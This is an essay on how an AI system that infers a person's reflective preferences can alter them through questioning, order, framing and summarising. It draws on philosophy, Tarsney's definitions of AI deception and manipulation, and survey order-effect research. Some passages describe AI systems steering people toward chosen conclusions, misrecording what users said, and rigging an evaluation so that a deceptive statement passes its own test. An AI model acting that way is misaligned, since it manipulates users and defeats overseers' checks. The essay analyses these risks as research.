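# The observer problem when an AI system computes a person's reflective preferences

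## Reflective preferences and why an AI system would compute them

A person's reflective preferences are what the person would want after reflecting under specified good conditions, such as having the relevant facts and enough time to think. Moral philosophers have long used the idea to explain how people can be wrong about their own good. An AI system acting on someone's behalf might serve the person better by following these preferences than by following the person's immediate request, but it would first have to work out what they are. The observer problem is that working them out may change them. The system must choose what to ask, what to bring up and when to stop, and those choices may help produce the preferences it reports.

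### Wanting and wanting on reflection

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often don't notice. Milk is hard to digest and would worsen his upset stomach and his dehydration, while clear fluids would soon make him feel better. A Lonnie who knew all this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, even knowing that the actual Lonnie would find them distasteful.

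Lonnie wants to feel better and has picked the wrong drink, which is a mistake about means. Reflection can also change what people want when they have made no mistake of that sort. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines Denny, who is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano although he knows that donating the money to the Against Malaria Foundation would save several lives in expectation. If he imagined more vividly what saving those lives means, he would want to donate. Betty, another of Carlsmith's cases, feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she learned that it came from a desire to impress a friend. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco for a holiday, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays money for each swap. On reflection, she would revise her preferences so that they were no longer circular.

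To help Lonnie, an AI system needs a medical fact that a doctor can check. No such check exists for what Denny would want, which depends on what he pictures and how vividly. If a friend got him to picture thirty years of evenings at the keyboard, he might become keener on the piano.

The idealization is the improvement that turns actual preferences into reflective ones. Carlsmith lists many candidates, among them full relevant information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, the removal of biases, consistency, and the final outcome of a long process of argument. The choice matters because Denny would prefer the charity under an idealization that adds vividness, but may still prefer his piano under one that adds only consistency. A claim about someone's reflective preferences is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the conditions.

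An endpoint is the set of preferences that a person, or a simulation of the person, holds when a process of reflection stops. It occurs at a definite time, and someone can record it. Nobody can observe a reflective preference this way, because it concerns what the person would prefer under conditions they may never be in. A system has to infer it, usually from endpoints, and an endpoint may be poor evidence if the reflection drew on only half the facts or lasted an hour when the question needed a month.

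### Ideal advisors

The best-known modern versions of the idea that reflection determines a person's good come from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. In a 1979 book, Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, a careful confrontation with relevant information. He named this process "cognitive psychotherapy" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The information need not be complete, because Brandt's patient has to consider only "all available relevant information" (Velleman 1988).

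Railton set a more demanding standard. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with complete knowledge of his own body, psychology, history and circumstances. Railton calls the improved person A+, and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. Roughly, whatever satisfies those wants is good for A in a nonmoral sense. Railton doesn't use what A+ wants for himself because it would be a bad guide to what is good for A. A+ has no use for further information, since he already has all there is, but A may need it badly.

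Rosati (1995) labeled this family of views "Ideal Advisor" theories and included those of Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls. Another common name is full-information theories. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends versions on which the improved person's wants make things good for the actual person, rather than merely indicating what is good.

David Enoch uses the example of a watch to raise an objection to that last claim. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery before reading it, because there is a correct time that does not depend on the watch. If the reading made it three o'clock, there would be no point in improving the watch. So if a person's wants make things good for her, why improve the wants first? Sobel replies that information gives her a more accurate grasp of what each option would be like, and that this is reason enough. He compares this to a careful test of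 which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is about equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not always affect the same flavour. They can also run the test double-blind, so that nobody steers it toward an answer they would like. The testers can take all these precautions without assuming any fact about which flavour is best apart from her liking it.

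The reply seems right for preferences about ice cream. Larger matters are harder because nobody can try two careers or two moral outlooks in quick succession and then choose. Enoch's watch example still leaves a practical difficulty, because an engineer who wants to know whether an AI system has computed someone's reflective preferences correctly has no more reliable standard to check the result against. The engineer can check whether the process met the specified conditions, but Carlsmith doubts that any one set of conditions has special authority.

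### A target and a yardstick

An AI system could use the result as a target, which is to say that it could act so as to bring about what the person would want on reflection. This would be a departure from common practice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how researchers usually infer what people want from what they choose. The most common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option c rise with its expected utility:

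P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U is the person's utility function, the numerical measure of how much she values each outcome, and E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from c. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the best option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. The model treats her mistakes as random noise. But Lonnie orders milk because he misunderstands why he feels ill, and a system that fitted this model to his orders without also modelling his false belief would conclude that he values milk.

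Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object more broadly that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences shift over time and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear what a system would be matching. They propose aligning a system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of with preferences. Using reflective preferences is a different remedy, which keeps the person's own wants as the target but in an improved form. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" applies this idea to humanity as a whole.

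A system could also use reflective preferences to judge whether an influence on someone was acceptable. Suppose a chatbot talks Denny out of the piano. Whether it helped or manipulated him seems to depend, at least partly, on whether he would stand by the new choice after thinking it through.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, uses this idea to define deception and manipulation. He defines both by their effects on people, because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and because a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous regardless of its internal states. He also wants to rule out paternalism. A standard that only required people to end up with justified beliefs would let a system conceal evidence about vaccine side effects to keep them confident in vaccines. Tarsney therefore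 compares a statement's effect with what the addressee would accept under what he calls semi-ideal conditions.

A person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question or choice if someone has presented her with all the available relevant information and given her enough time to deliberate, given how hard it is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. These conditions fall well short of Railton's A+. The person may lack facts that are not public, draw the wrong conclusion from the records in front of her, or reason badly, and her time is limited. Tarsney chose these weaker conditions so that researchers could put actual people in them, or close to them, and see what they believe and do.

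A statement is deceptive, with respect to a question, if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs "further away from the beliefs that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". It is manipulative, with respect to a choice, if it tends to move her behaviour further away from what she would endorse under those conditions. She endorses a belief or choice if, from the semi-ideal standpoint, she would regard it as rational or otherwise appropriate for her actual circumstances. Tarsney acknowledges that this approach draws on ideal-advisor theories. As in Railton's theory, the better-placed self judges on behalf of the actual one.

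Suppose a woman gives a claim a probability of 30% but would give it 60% under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that tends to lower her estimate is deceptive. A statement that tends to raise it to 95% is also deceptive, because it leaves her 35 points from 60% when she started 30 points away. One that moves her to 80% is not deceptive, because she ends up only 20 points away. A statement can be deceptive under this definition even if it is true. Choices have no such scale, so Tarsney uses a simple ranking. A statement is manipulative if it tends to get her to choose an option that she would rank lower, from the semi-ideal standpoint, than the one she would have chosen without the system's intervention.

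Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that behavioural definitions of this kind miss what is distinctive about strategic deception, in which a system acts on something like a desire that the victim believe a falsehood. The objection matters for detecting scheming systems, but it matters less for judging an influence on preferences. Berger's own definition requires the victim to end up with a false belief, or at least to miss a true one, and a chatbot could push Denny toward the piano or the charity without either effect.

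The direct way to apply Tarsney's test is to compare what people believe or choose at baseline and after hearing from the AI system with what they endorse in the nearest thing to semi-ideal conditions that researchers can arrange. Tarsney calls this unrealistic at scale, because testing a single model would take thousands of hours of human work and developers can cheaply produce many variants of each model. He proposes to hand part of the job to "defensive systems", AI systems that detect misleading statements and add context to them. Developers could train such a system by rewarding statements whose effects on people match the observed results of sustained inquiry. This would be expensive, but they would need to do it only once per generation of AI. Tarsney points to earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who in 2018 tried to predict the outcome of long human reflection from a few slow,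 careful judgments and many quick ones.

### The observer problem

At this point an AI system is helping to produce the standard by which people judge AI systems. If the same system may be influencing the person, that influence may also affect the standard. Suppose the assistant that moved the woman's estimate from 30% to 95% also runs the sessions meant to reveal her semi-ideal belief, and presents the same selection of facts in the same light. The sessions may well end at 95%. By that standard, the assistant's original statement moved her to exactly the right estimate, so a deceptive statement passes the test. The problem is more direct when the result serves as a target, because the system may then act on wants that it helped to create and describe them as the person's own.

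Tarsney's proposal partly protects against this, since his defensive systems are separate from the systems they monitor and their training relies on what people conclude after sustained inquiry. But on most questions of any difficulty, there is far more information than anyone can read, so someone or something has to choose what to present, and an AI system is an obvious candidate.

Railton noticed an early form of the difficulty. He observes in a footnote that giving someone the information and abilities of A+ may "perturb his psychology" and so alter what the observer was trying to measure, and that even asking people about their present preferences tends to affect the answers. He thought this showed the need for a "perturbation theory", an account of how the measurement disturbs the thing measured, but was not a sufficient reason for scepticism about people's interests. Elsewhere he suggests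 that one might work out A+'s wants by changing A's beliefs a few at a time, provided that the order of the changes makes no difference to the result, which he concedes is "a big 'if'". In Railton's thought experiment A simply has all the facts, but an AI system that carries out the procedure has to supply them in some order and stop somewhere.

### Three designs

A Socratic questioner asks questions and is designed to leave the reasons and the conclusion to the person. It might ask Denny what he expects the piano to add to his life, follow up on his answers, and record whatever he settles on as the endpoint.

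A debate assistant presents opposing arguments for the person to judge. This is related to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in which two similar AI agents argue before a human. Denny would hear a case for the piano and a case for the donation, and the endpoint would be his preference after hearing both.

A sealed simulation runs a model of the person's reflection and has no contact with the living person until it produces a result. Denny would go about his week while the simulation worked through the question, and the endpoint would be what the simulated Denny preferred when the simulation stopped.

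## How a system can shape the endpoint it measures

Ana must decide whether to move home to care for her father. She asks an AI system to help her find out what she would want after thinking it through, and a week later the system reports that she would rather move. Another system that followed the same rules of good reflection might have reported that she would rather stay where she is. The difference could come from a change in Ana, from what each system chose to raise and when, or from an error in what a system recorded about her. These three causes need separate names because a design that removes one may leave the others.

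### Disturbance, selection and misrepresentation

Disturbance is a change that questions, arguments or an announced result cause in the living person. Suppose the system asks Ana how she would feel if her father fell while home alone. She had never pictured this before, and now she can't stop. Even if the system deleted her answer, the question would still have changed the person it questions the next day.

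*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of this kind in 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation, and the other half got one immediately. Those who answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group, and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each one, compared with 81 seconds. They also more often accepted recommendations that broke a requirement in their instructions (52% compared with 39%). The questions may not explain all of this, because the assistant also tailored its recommendations to people's answers, and people have less reason to object to a recommendation that fits them better. Still, a system that asks Ana several questions before proposing a conclusion may make her less inclined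 to check it.

In selection, the system's choice of questions, order, framing, considerations and stopping point affects which reachable endpoint a person arrives at. Ana might have her father's health, a likely promotion, a sister who lives near him and the price of a carer to think about. A session on his health and the promotion could end differently from a session on the sister and the carer, even if both are honest and equally long. Ana could have reached either endpoint by reflecting in good faith, and the system's choices determine which one she reaches.

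Misrepresentation occurs when the system's summary or model of a person differs from the person in a way that affects the result. If Ana says she would move if her sister can't help, and the system records only that she would move, the result is wrong about her, even though she hasn't changed and the questions may have been good. A wrong entry for her age would count only if the result depended on it.

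A live conversation can easily involve all of these at once, but they can also occur separately. In a sealed simulation, a model of Ana reflects while she is at work, so there is no disturbance until someone tells her the result. There is still selection, because the operator has to decide which considerations the simulated Ana meets and in what order. Disturbance can also occur without selection. Ana might reach the same endpoint regardless of the questions and their order, but still take her father's situation more seriously than she would have if nobody had asked her anything.

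*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) contains an example of selection without disturbance. The study gave language models the starting beliefs of real participants, then compared how far the simulated and real participants' beliefs moved. Each topic had two opposed wordings. The wording had no significant effect on the size of the change among the people for any topic, but it did for some of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 on universal basic income. In one comparison, Claude's simulated participants moved by −0.50 under one wording and −0.13 under the other, while the people moved by −0.43 and −0.36. The choice of wording shaped the simulated endpoint with no living person present. The simulation also misrepresented the people, at least if the lack of a significant effect among them means that the wording had little or no effect on how far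 their beliefs moved. The wording had, however, already shifted the people's initial beliefs on two of the topics.

### Steering

Steering means choosing a questioning policy because of the endpoint it leads to. It can work through any of the influences above. A system that steers Ana toward moving might dwell on the fall until she is frightened, raise her career only when she is tired of the subject, or write "would move" where she said "might". All of these can also happen without that aim. For example, a system might raise duty before career because it goes through topics in reverse alphabetical order, and that order would still affect where Ana ends up.

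Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a clear example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A child can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and will treat one parent's answer as final. Rewards come more easily in banking, so the example assigns it a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child picks the career by picking which parent to ask, and a child who maximises reward will ask the mother. The mother answers honestly, but Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the child isn't really learning anything in this case.

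A child who asks the mother because she will say yes and the father will say no is steering the result. A child who asks her only because she is in the next room gets the same result without steering. The two would act differently if the parents' answers were reversed, since the first child would go to the father and the second would still ask whoever was nearest. This test can apply to an AI system even if it has no intentions, because training that rewards certain endpoints can produce a policy that leads to them.

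A counsellor may leave the hardest question until last because she expects Ana will then reach a decision she can live with. Even if the counsellor is right, she has steered Ana, and her prediction has shaped the evidence about what Ana would want.

### Random error, persuasion and manipulation

Ana might tap 4 on a five-point scale when she meant 5, and on another day she might tap 3. Errors like these scatter around some value, so averaging many answers removes most of them. Averaging does not remove a bias that is the same every time. If every session opens with duty, a hundred sessions may well give the same result, which will look more trustworthy than it is.

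*Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter on measuring values that people have not yet worked out, makes a similar distinction between random error, which questioning can cause by confusing people, and systematic error, which it can cause by hinting at the "correct" response. Questioning can also make people's judgments too extreme by suggesting that their opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are. A report that Ana "wants to move" could have that effect if she leaned only slightly toward moving, and she might come to believe the report. In practice, noise and selection can be hard to tell apart. If the order of topics varied between sessions and nobody recorded it, Ana's answers would look random even though each had a cause.

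Someone who tries to persuade a living person of a chosen conclusion is steering by disturbing that person. But a questioner with no conclusion in mind can disturb Ana just as much, and the operator of a sealed simulation can steer its result without persuading anyone.

Manipulation differs because the word implies a negative judgment, which in Tarsney's definition depends on the person's own ranking under semi-ideal conditions. Saying that a system influenced Ana's endpoint implies no such judgment, since the influence may have improved it. The counsellor is steering, but she isn't manipulating Ana in Tarsney's sense if Ana would rank the resulting choice at least as high as the one she would otherwise have made. A system can also manipulate in his sense without steering, because only the effect counts. Neutral terms are also more practical here, because judging whether Ana was manipulated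 requires a standard, and that standard would be her reflective preference, which nobody has yet established.

### A formal statement

Let s be the person's starting state, which includes her beliefs, wants and mood. Let π be a questioning policy, the rule by which a system picks the next question, framing or consideration and decides when to stop. E(s, π) is the endpoint that π leads to from s. The endpoint is policy-independent if

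E(s, π) = E(s, π′) for all admissible policies π and π′.

A policy is admissible if it breaks no accepted rule of good reflection, such as the rules against lying and coercion. Without this restriction, hardly anyone's endpoint would be policy-independent, since a severe enough threat can change almost any preference. But the restriction can also make policy-independence too easy to satisfy. If an engineer declared only one policy admissible, Ana's endpoint would automatically be policy-independent, and the engineer would learn nothing about her from that.

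The influence of a policy π is the distance between its endpoint and the endpoint of a reference policy π0:

I(π) = d(E(s, π), E(s, π0))

If the endpoint is a single number, d can be the absolute difference. If it is a ranking of options, d could count the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite order. If reflection is partly random, E(s, π) is a probability distribution over endpoints, and d compares two distributions. The choice of measure matters because equal distances can have different practical effects. On a scale where positive numbers mean moving home, the distance from +0.2 to +0.6 equals the distance from −0.2 to +0.2, but only the second difference changes what Ana does.

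A sealed simulation starts from a model of the person, ŝ, so it computes E(ŝ, π). The error from misrepresenting the person is the gap between E(ŝ, π) and E(s, π) under the same policy. A simulated Ana could reach the same endpoint under every admissible policy, and that endpoint could still differ from the real Ana's. The difficulty with the living Ana is that a system can question her from state s only once, because she is in another state by the second session. Nobody can therefore directly observe both E(s, π) and E(s, π′).

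Decision theory has an older version of this requirement, the principle of invariance. As Slovic describes it in *The Construction of Preference*, a person's preferences should not depend on how the options are described (description invariance) or on the method used to elicit the preferences (procedure invariance). Policy-independence also covers which considerations come up, in what order, and when the process stops. Slovic opens with a joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to describe views of value. One baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." If preferences were like body temperature, even a bad reading would measure something that already existed. Slovic concludes from the evidence that the third umpire's view fits better, because people often construct their preferences while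 someone is eliciting them.

There may still be definite facts about how strongly each consideration moves Ana and how she reacts when two of them conflict. But when policy-independence fails, those facts alone don't determine where she ends up.

The choice of whom to ask can change the endpoint even when it doesn't change the expected result. Armstrong and colleagues consider a version of the career example in which the child doesn't know what either parent will say, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Asking either parent gives a 50% chance of banking. The researchers call this process "unriggable" because the child's choice doesn't affect the expected result. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the choice of parent still decides the career. The researchers reserve the stronger term "uninfluenceable" for a process that only uncovers what the environment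 has already determined, as when the parents are certain to agree.

Policy-independence is closer to this stronger condition because it requires each person's starting state to determine their endpoint. So if a company compares two questioning policies on thousands of users and finds the same average endpoint under both, either policy may still have influenced individual users.

### Two considerations in two orders

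Suppose Ana's leaning starts at 0, and positive values favor moving home. Duty to her father adds 0.4 and her career subtracts 0.4, but a consideration counts half as much if it opposes her current leaning.

If the system brings up duty first, her leaning rises from 0 to +0.4. Career now opposes her leaning, so it counts as −0.2 instead of −0.4. She ends at +0.2, so she moves.

If the system raises career first, her leaning falls from 0 to −0.4. Duty then adds only +0.2 because it goes against that leaning, so she ends at −0.2 and stays.

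Ana has heard the same facts in both cases, and nobody has lied to her. Both policies seem admissible, so her endpoint isn't policy-independent. It is also path-dependent, meaning it varies with the order or route of reflection even when the material is the same.

The endpoint depends on order because Ana halves the weight of opposing considerations. If each consideration has weight w, and an opposing one keeps a fraction k of its weight, she ends at w(1 − k) in the direction of whichever came first. She ends at 0 in either order when k = 1, and the second consideration has no effect when k = 0. The gap between the two endpoints is 2w(1 − k), which is 0.4 for the numbers above, so order matters most when the considerations are weighty and she discounts opposition heavily.

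This rule is only an illustration, and it would take experiments on order effects to find out whether real people behave anything like this. Ana also may not be making a mistake. If we treat the halving as a bias and stipulate that her idealization removes it, she ends at 0 whatever the order, which is policy-independent but doesn't tell her what to do. Or one could say that a person who has begun to commit herself to her father is entitled to give less weight to reasons against that commitment.

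### The reference policy

We can call one of these orders an influence only if we say what we are comparing it with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that anyone who says an AI system influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?" Their own answer is an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. They represent what a person wants by a reward function that can change over time, and they call its course under inaction its natural evolution. By their definition, a system influences the person if it changes the probability of any course the reward function might take, compared with inaction.

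Doing nothing is only one candidate for Ana's π0. She could also write about the decision alone, or talk to a friend who asks her questions. Suppose her leaning is 0 if she does nothing, she begins with her father if she writes alone, and the friend begins by asking about her job. If the same halving rule applies, the measured influence of the two orders is as follows.

| Reference policy | Endpoint under π0 | Influence of duty first | Influence of career first |
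|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Solitary writing | +0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A friend's questions | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

So the measured influence on Ana of a system that raises duty first can be zero or as large as either order ever produces, depending on the choice of π0, which has nothing to do with the system. Its developer could make the measured influence low by picking a convenient π0.

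None of the candidates is obviously the right one. Silence isn't neutral, because Ana's thinking still goes wherever her father's phone calls and her manager's emails take it. It also has to last for a definite time, and a silent hour may leave her at 0 when a silent month would not. If she doesn't reflect in that time, the comparison is with her unreflective leaning, which isn't what she asked about. Solitary writing gives her privacy, but she may keep returning to the same worry. The friend knows her well, but may hate the thought of her moving to another city. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that an inaction policy is hard to define in practice, but still think it is useful for theoretical analysis. They say developers should be especially careful about influence where an inaction policy is hardest to define.

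Justifying π0 as the zero point looks very much like justifying one idealization over another. Even with a justified baseline, zero influence isn't always the goal. If Ana believes a carer costs twice as much as one really does, a system that corrects her may change her endpoint a good deal, and I(π) will count the correction the same way it counts a trick of ordering. Carroll and colleagues make the related objection that systems relying only on the preferences people would have had under inaction give up any chance of helping people improve on those preferences.

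One can avoid using the reference policy π0 by measuring the largest distance between the endpoints of any two admissible policies. For Ana's two orders, this distance is 0.4. The largest distance still depends on which policies count as admissible, and adding another can increase it.

### Where selection enters

Ana's example varies only the order, but a working system has many more choices to make. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a simple preference questioner that the researchers used as a baseline. The questioner must ask one question per turn and offer set levels, such as a scale from 1 to 5, to make answering easy. After a fixed number of turns, it must write a profile of the user's most important preferences, up to a set number. This questioner only finds out how people like information presented. The same instructions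 would leave much of the outcome to the system if they were used on a question like Ana's.

The choice of questions comes first and probably has the largest effect. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) point out in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people can't know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so they have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. Ana is more likely to start from loyalty if the system asks about her father, and from ambition if it asks about the next ten years.

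The form of a question can change the answer even when the subject stays the same. Slovic describes a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino in which people considered two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When people chose which bet to play, they split about evenly. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% then set a higher minimum selling price on the riskier one. A system would infer that these people preferred the safer bet if it asked only for choices, but the riskier bet if it asked only for prices.

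Letting people describe themselves in their own words doesn't solve the problem either. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which as few as two observed choices predicted people's preferences as well as the prompts they had written to describe them. People also misjudged which method worked better and often picked the less accurate one. If Ana chose how the system should question her, she might not choose the most accurate method.

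Order gets harder to control as the number of considerations grows. Two considerations can be presented in two orders, five in 120, and ten in more than three and a half million. An adaptive questioner makes this harder still because its next question depends on the last answer. If it first asks Ana about her father's health and she mentions guilt, it may follow up on guilt for the rest of the session. The opening question then affects what she considers as well as the order.

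*Framing Matters* (2026) defines framing as a difference in presentation that alters a judgment without changing the underlying facts. For example, the system could describe the same arrangement to Ana as hiring a carer for her father or as leaving him with a carer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a small survey in which people scored equivalent versions of the same prompt. Across two pairs of prompts, the average score shifted by 17.7 points between versions, although the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Two pairs are too few to show how large such shifts usually are, but they suggest that a system can't assume two wordings with the same meaning will get the same answer.

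When a conversation is too long to carry forward whole, the system has to summarize it. If a profile has room for five preferences and Ana has expressed nine, the system must choose which four to drop, which is selection even if every remaining line is accurate. Inaccurate lines also misrepresent her. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of media interviews and Amazon reviews with the originals. Most of the models it tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo, changed the framing in between 14.5% and 16% of cases, and a small model called Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Newer models may do better. But if a summary made Ana's warm account of her father neutral and the system used that summary to choose its next question, the error would affect the rest of the conversation. If she read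 the summary, it might also change how she felt.

The choice of when to stop can decide the result even when nobody disputes the order. With duty first, Ana stands at +0.4 after one consideration and at +0.2 after two. A system designed only to avoid wasting her time might stop as soon as her leaning passed 0.3 in either direction. It would end every session after one consideration, at +0.4 or −0.4, and report a strong preference. Requiring both considerations would prevent this, but Ana also has a sister and the price of a carer to think about, and someone would have to decide whether those count. Stopping when she says she has made up her mind seems more respectful, but with duty first she might say so before her career came up.

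## What questioning does to people's answers

Nobody can question the real Ana twice from the same starting state, but researchers can randomly divide a large sample into groups, question each group differently, and check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. This doesn't show what any one person would have said if questioned differently. Most of these experiments also last minutes, while a decision like Ana's could take weeks. Everyone in a group gets the same questions, but an AI reflection partner can adapt each question to the last answer. These experiments are still the clearest evidence of how much a questioner can change what people say.

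### Preferences constructed during questioning

Like the casino gamblers, participants in an earlier laboratory experiment often chose one bet and then priced the other higher. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had 173 students choose between pairs of bets and later set a price on each bet. Of these, 73% put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The usual explanation is that people form a preference from whatever the question draws their attention to. A price is a sum of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the chance of losing.

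The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or confusion explained the reversals, and in 1979 they published experiments meant to discredit the finding. The reversals persisted, even when participants played for real money.

People who reversed may still have had a preference between the bets. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman had participants choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash, as well as between the two bets. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular preferences. Nearly two thirds came from people pricing the riskier bet too high, given their own choices between that bet and cash. Many participants may therefore have had fairly orderly preferences that the pricing question measured badly.

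### The Clinton–Gore poll

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton and his vice-president, Al Gore, were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. Clinton was called honest by 50% of those asked about him first and 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 percentage points in answers to the first question but only 3 in answers to the second, although Gallup had told respondents nothing new about either man. Wang and Busemeyer use this poll as their main example in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (2013).

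This is an assimilation effect, in the terms of *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, because the order brought the answers closer together. A contrast effect pushes them apart, as in a 1995 Gallup poll on the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. Among people who answered yes or no, 48% called Gingrich honest when his name came first, but only 41% did after answering about Dole. Dole's figure rose slightly, from 69% to 71%.

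An earlier question can also affect a broader judgment. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a December 2008 poll in which 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among people who had just answered a question about George W. Bush's performance as president, 88% said so.

### A prediction from quantum theory

In quantum physics, two measurements are non-commuting if the results depend on which comes first. Wang and Busemeyer use the mathematics of such measurements to model questions, but they don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

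In their model, an arrow S of length 1 represents a person's beliefs, and each possible answer corresponds to a direction, or a set of directions, in the same space. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection, or shadow, onto that direction or set. Once the person has answered, the arrow turns to lie along the chosen answer, and its new direction determines the probabilities for the next question.

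Wang and Busemeyer give a simplified example with two dimensions. The arrow starts where the chance of a "yes" is 70% for Clinton and 96% for Gore, and the two "yes" directions are 45 degrees apart. After either answer to the first question, the chance of a "yes" to the second is 50%, whichever question comes first, so the 26-point gap between Clinton and Gore disappears when each is asked about second.

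A model that can bend to fit any order effect would explain little. This one makes a prediction with no adjustable numbers. For any two yes-or-no questions A and B,

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

The order of the questions may change people's answers, but the total share of people who give different answers to the two questions has to stay the same.

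The proof is short. Let A and B now stand for the projections onto the two "yes" answers, and let I − A and I − B stand for the projections onto "no". Projecting twice onto the same answer has the same effect as projecting once. The probability of "yes" to A and then "no" to B is ⟨S, A(I − B)A S⟩, and the middle part expands to A − ABA. For "no" and then "yes", the middle part is (I − A)B(I − A), which expands to B − AB − BA + ABA. When we add the two, the ABA terms cancel and leave

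A + B − AB − BA

Swapping A and B leaves this expression unchanged, so the total must be the same in either order.

The Clinton–Gore poll fits the equality very closely. Among those who said yes or no to both questions, 22.1% said yes to one and no to the other when Clinton came first, and 22.5% did when Gore came first. Wang and Busemeyer tested six data sets, and five showed no significant departure from the equality. Two of those five were laboratory experiments in which this share differed between the two orders by 7.6 and 4.3 percentage points. With only 224 usable participants each, these experiments were too small to establish that the true difference is zero.

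In 2014 Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues applied the test to 70 national surveys, most with more than 1,000 respondents. According to the summary in Busemeyer and Wang (2015), the results fit the equality well. Under the equality, if changing the question order raises the share of people who say "yes" to A and "no" to B, it should lower the share with the reverse pattern by the same amount. The correlation between the two changes was −0.82, and perfect cancellation would give −1. Question pairs with no order effect satisfy the equality automatically, so only pairs with an order effect can test it.

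### Where the comparison with physics helps and fails

The comparison helps because it treats a question as an event that changes the person, and because it gives a precise prediction that other theories of order effects now have to match.

*Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* presents "repeat-choice" models, based on ordinary probability, that predict the equality or make it very likely. These models fit the survey data about as well as the quantum model does.

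A simple rule shows how this is possible. Suppose everyone had a settled opinion of both politicians before Gallup called: 47% thought both were honest, 28% only Gore, 5% only Clinton, and 20% neither. Suppose also that a third of each group repeated their first answer when asked the second question. The table compares the rule's results with the actual answers of people who said yes or no.

| Who is honest? | Clinton first, poll | Clinton first, rule | Gore first, poll | Gore first, rule |
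|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 48.7% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 29.3% | 21.3% | 21.7% |

The rule satisfies the equality exactly, because repetition removes a third of the mixed answers in either order. It isn't a serious theory, since with four adjustable numbers it can fairly easily fit one poll well, and it can't produce the contrast between Gingrich and Dole. But it shows that the Clinton–Gore figures are compatible with every respondent having had a definite opinion all along.

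Physicists have stronger grounds for denying that particles have definite values before measurement than survey researchers have for denying that people hold opinions before being asked. Physicists can prepare many particles in the same state, and experiments based on John Bell's theorem rule out a large class of theories in which the values existed beforehand. A survey compares different people, who may have held different opinions from the start.

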